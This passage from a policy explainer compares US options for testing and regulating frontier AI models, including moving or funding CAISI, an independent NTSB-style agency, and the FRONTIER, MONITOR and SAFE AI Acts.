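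The current American system is closer to having separate civil and classified testers. They can check each other's work, and the civil tester can remain fairly open. But if they disagree, the public may see only one result, and the body with better access to the White House can prevail. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested a model days before the June export controls took it offline, but that CAISI's work had little influence on the decision.

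An independent agency could publish results that embarrass BIS, the NSA or a developer. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, works this way. Congress separated it from the Transportation Department in the 1970s. It publishes findings and recommendations but leaves rule-making to other agencies. An AI equivalent would have to build its own links with intelligence agencies and compete with them for staff. A fixed term would protect its director only as far as the courts let Congress limit the president's power to dismiss officials.

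Lawmakers have also considered moving CAISI. Transformer reports that the House Science Committee's bill calls for a study of moving it out of NIST but keeping it in the Commerce Department. Some lawmakers have discussed the departments of Energy, Defense or State instead, because Commerce's mission of promoting economic growth can conflict with safety. Energy has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. Defense would bring military expertise, but CAISI would probably find it harder to publish there and face more foreign distrust.

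Any of these designs would need more money. The House Science bill would raise CAISI's funding to only $20 million. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Transformer that this would let CAISI do "a little bit better, and a little bit more". The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million, slightly more than UK AISI appears to have.

### The three proposals in Congress

By December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

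| Proposal | Who tests | Who decides | What developers must meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | The government can block a dangerous model | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The government must approve a model before release | The conditions for a licence |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies | The Commerce Secretary can block a model | Safety standards set by the government |

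The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) began with a Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, who is named on the July version. Trahan, a Democrat, later revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The new version would let the regulator block models without binding federal standards, which could recreate the uncertainty of June 2026 unless the regulator published its own criteria.

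Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval for every advanced model it covers. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A formal system could help developers, who would know whom to ask and could challenge a refusal more easily than an informal request. It would also make the government responsible for each approval, so officials might become cautious and delay harmless models.

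Both bills rely on private testers, and the White House has moved in the same direction. Its new AI task force, SI Force, gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. If developers choose and pay their auditors, an auditor that reports too many problems may lose customers. A regulator could reduce this risk by assigning auditors to companies and repeating some of the auditors' tests.

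Experts disagree about whether private testers are necessary. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that government testing could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers and the private testing industry would have to start from scratch. Bearman worries that government evaluators alone could not keep up with the number of new models and the pace of their release, and wants qualified outsiders to have access too.

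The answer depends largely on staffing. The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed a plan that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but would not let it block them. Developers could release a model if CAISI missed a deadline. If five developers each released eight models a year, each test took 30 days, and CAISI had enough staff to test two models at a time, it could finish about 24 of the 40. The other 16 would be released without a completed test.

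The SAFE AI Act relies most on government testers. They would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before public release. Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had recommended that the government test internal models too, because companies often use their best models internally long before releasing them. CAISI could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI development. Hashim and colleagues believe it could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research.

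Under this proposal, developers could no longer avoid a licence order by refusing to be tested. They could still be slow to volunteer what they knew, although the bill would make them liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The tester would be separate from the official who blocks a release, but CAISI and BIS would both answer to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could ignore a bad result to help American companies, or pressure evaluators as a way of punishing a company.

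The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the power to stop models as "targeted emergency authority" for serious and immediate dangers. The Secretary would get this power almost at once, but most other measures would not start for 18 months, so the Secretary could halt a model before the evaluators who should supply the evidence were in place. The sponsors are still asking for comments on the bill, so they could shorten the gap or require the Secretary to consult CAISI's existing staff before issuing an order.

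The sponsors also promise incident reports and more transparency from AI companies. Those duties alone would not give government testers the right to publish their own findings. Congress could require CAISI to release a summary of each evaluation within 60 days unless an official gave written reasons for keeping it secret. The full version could then go to the congressional intelligence committees, whose members could question the test and the decision to classify it.
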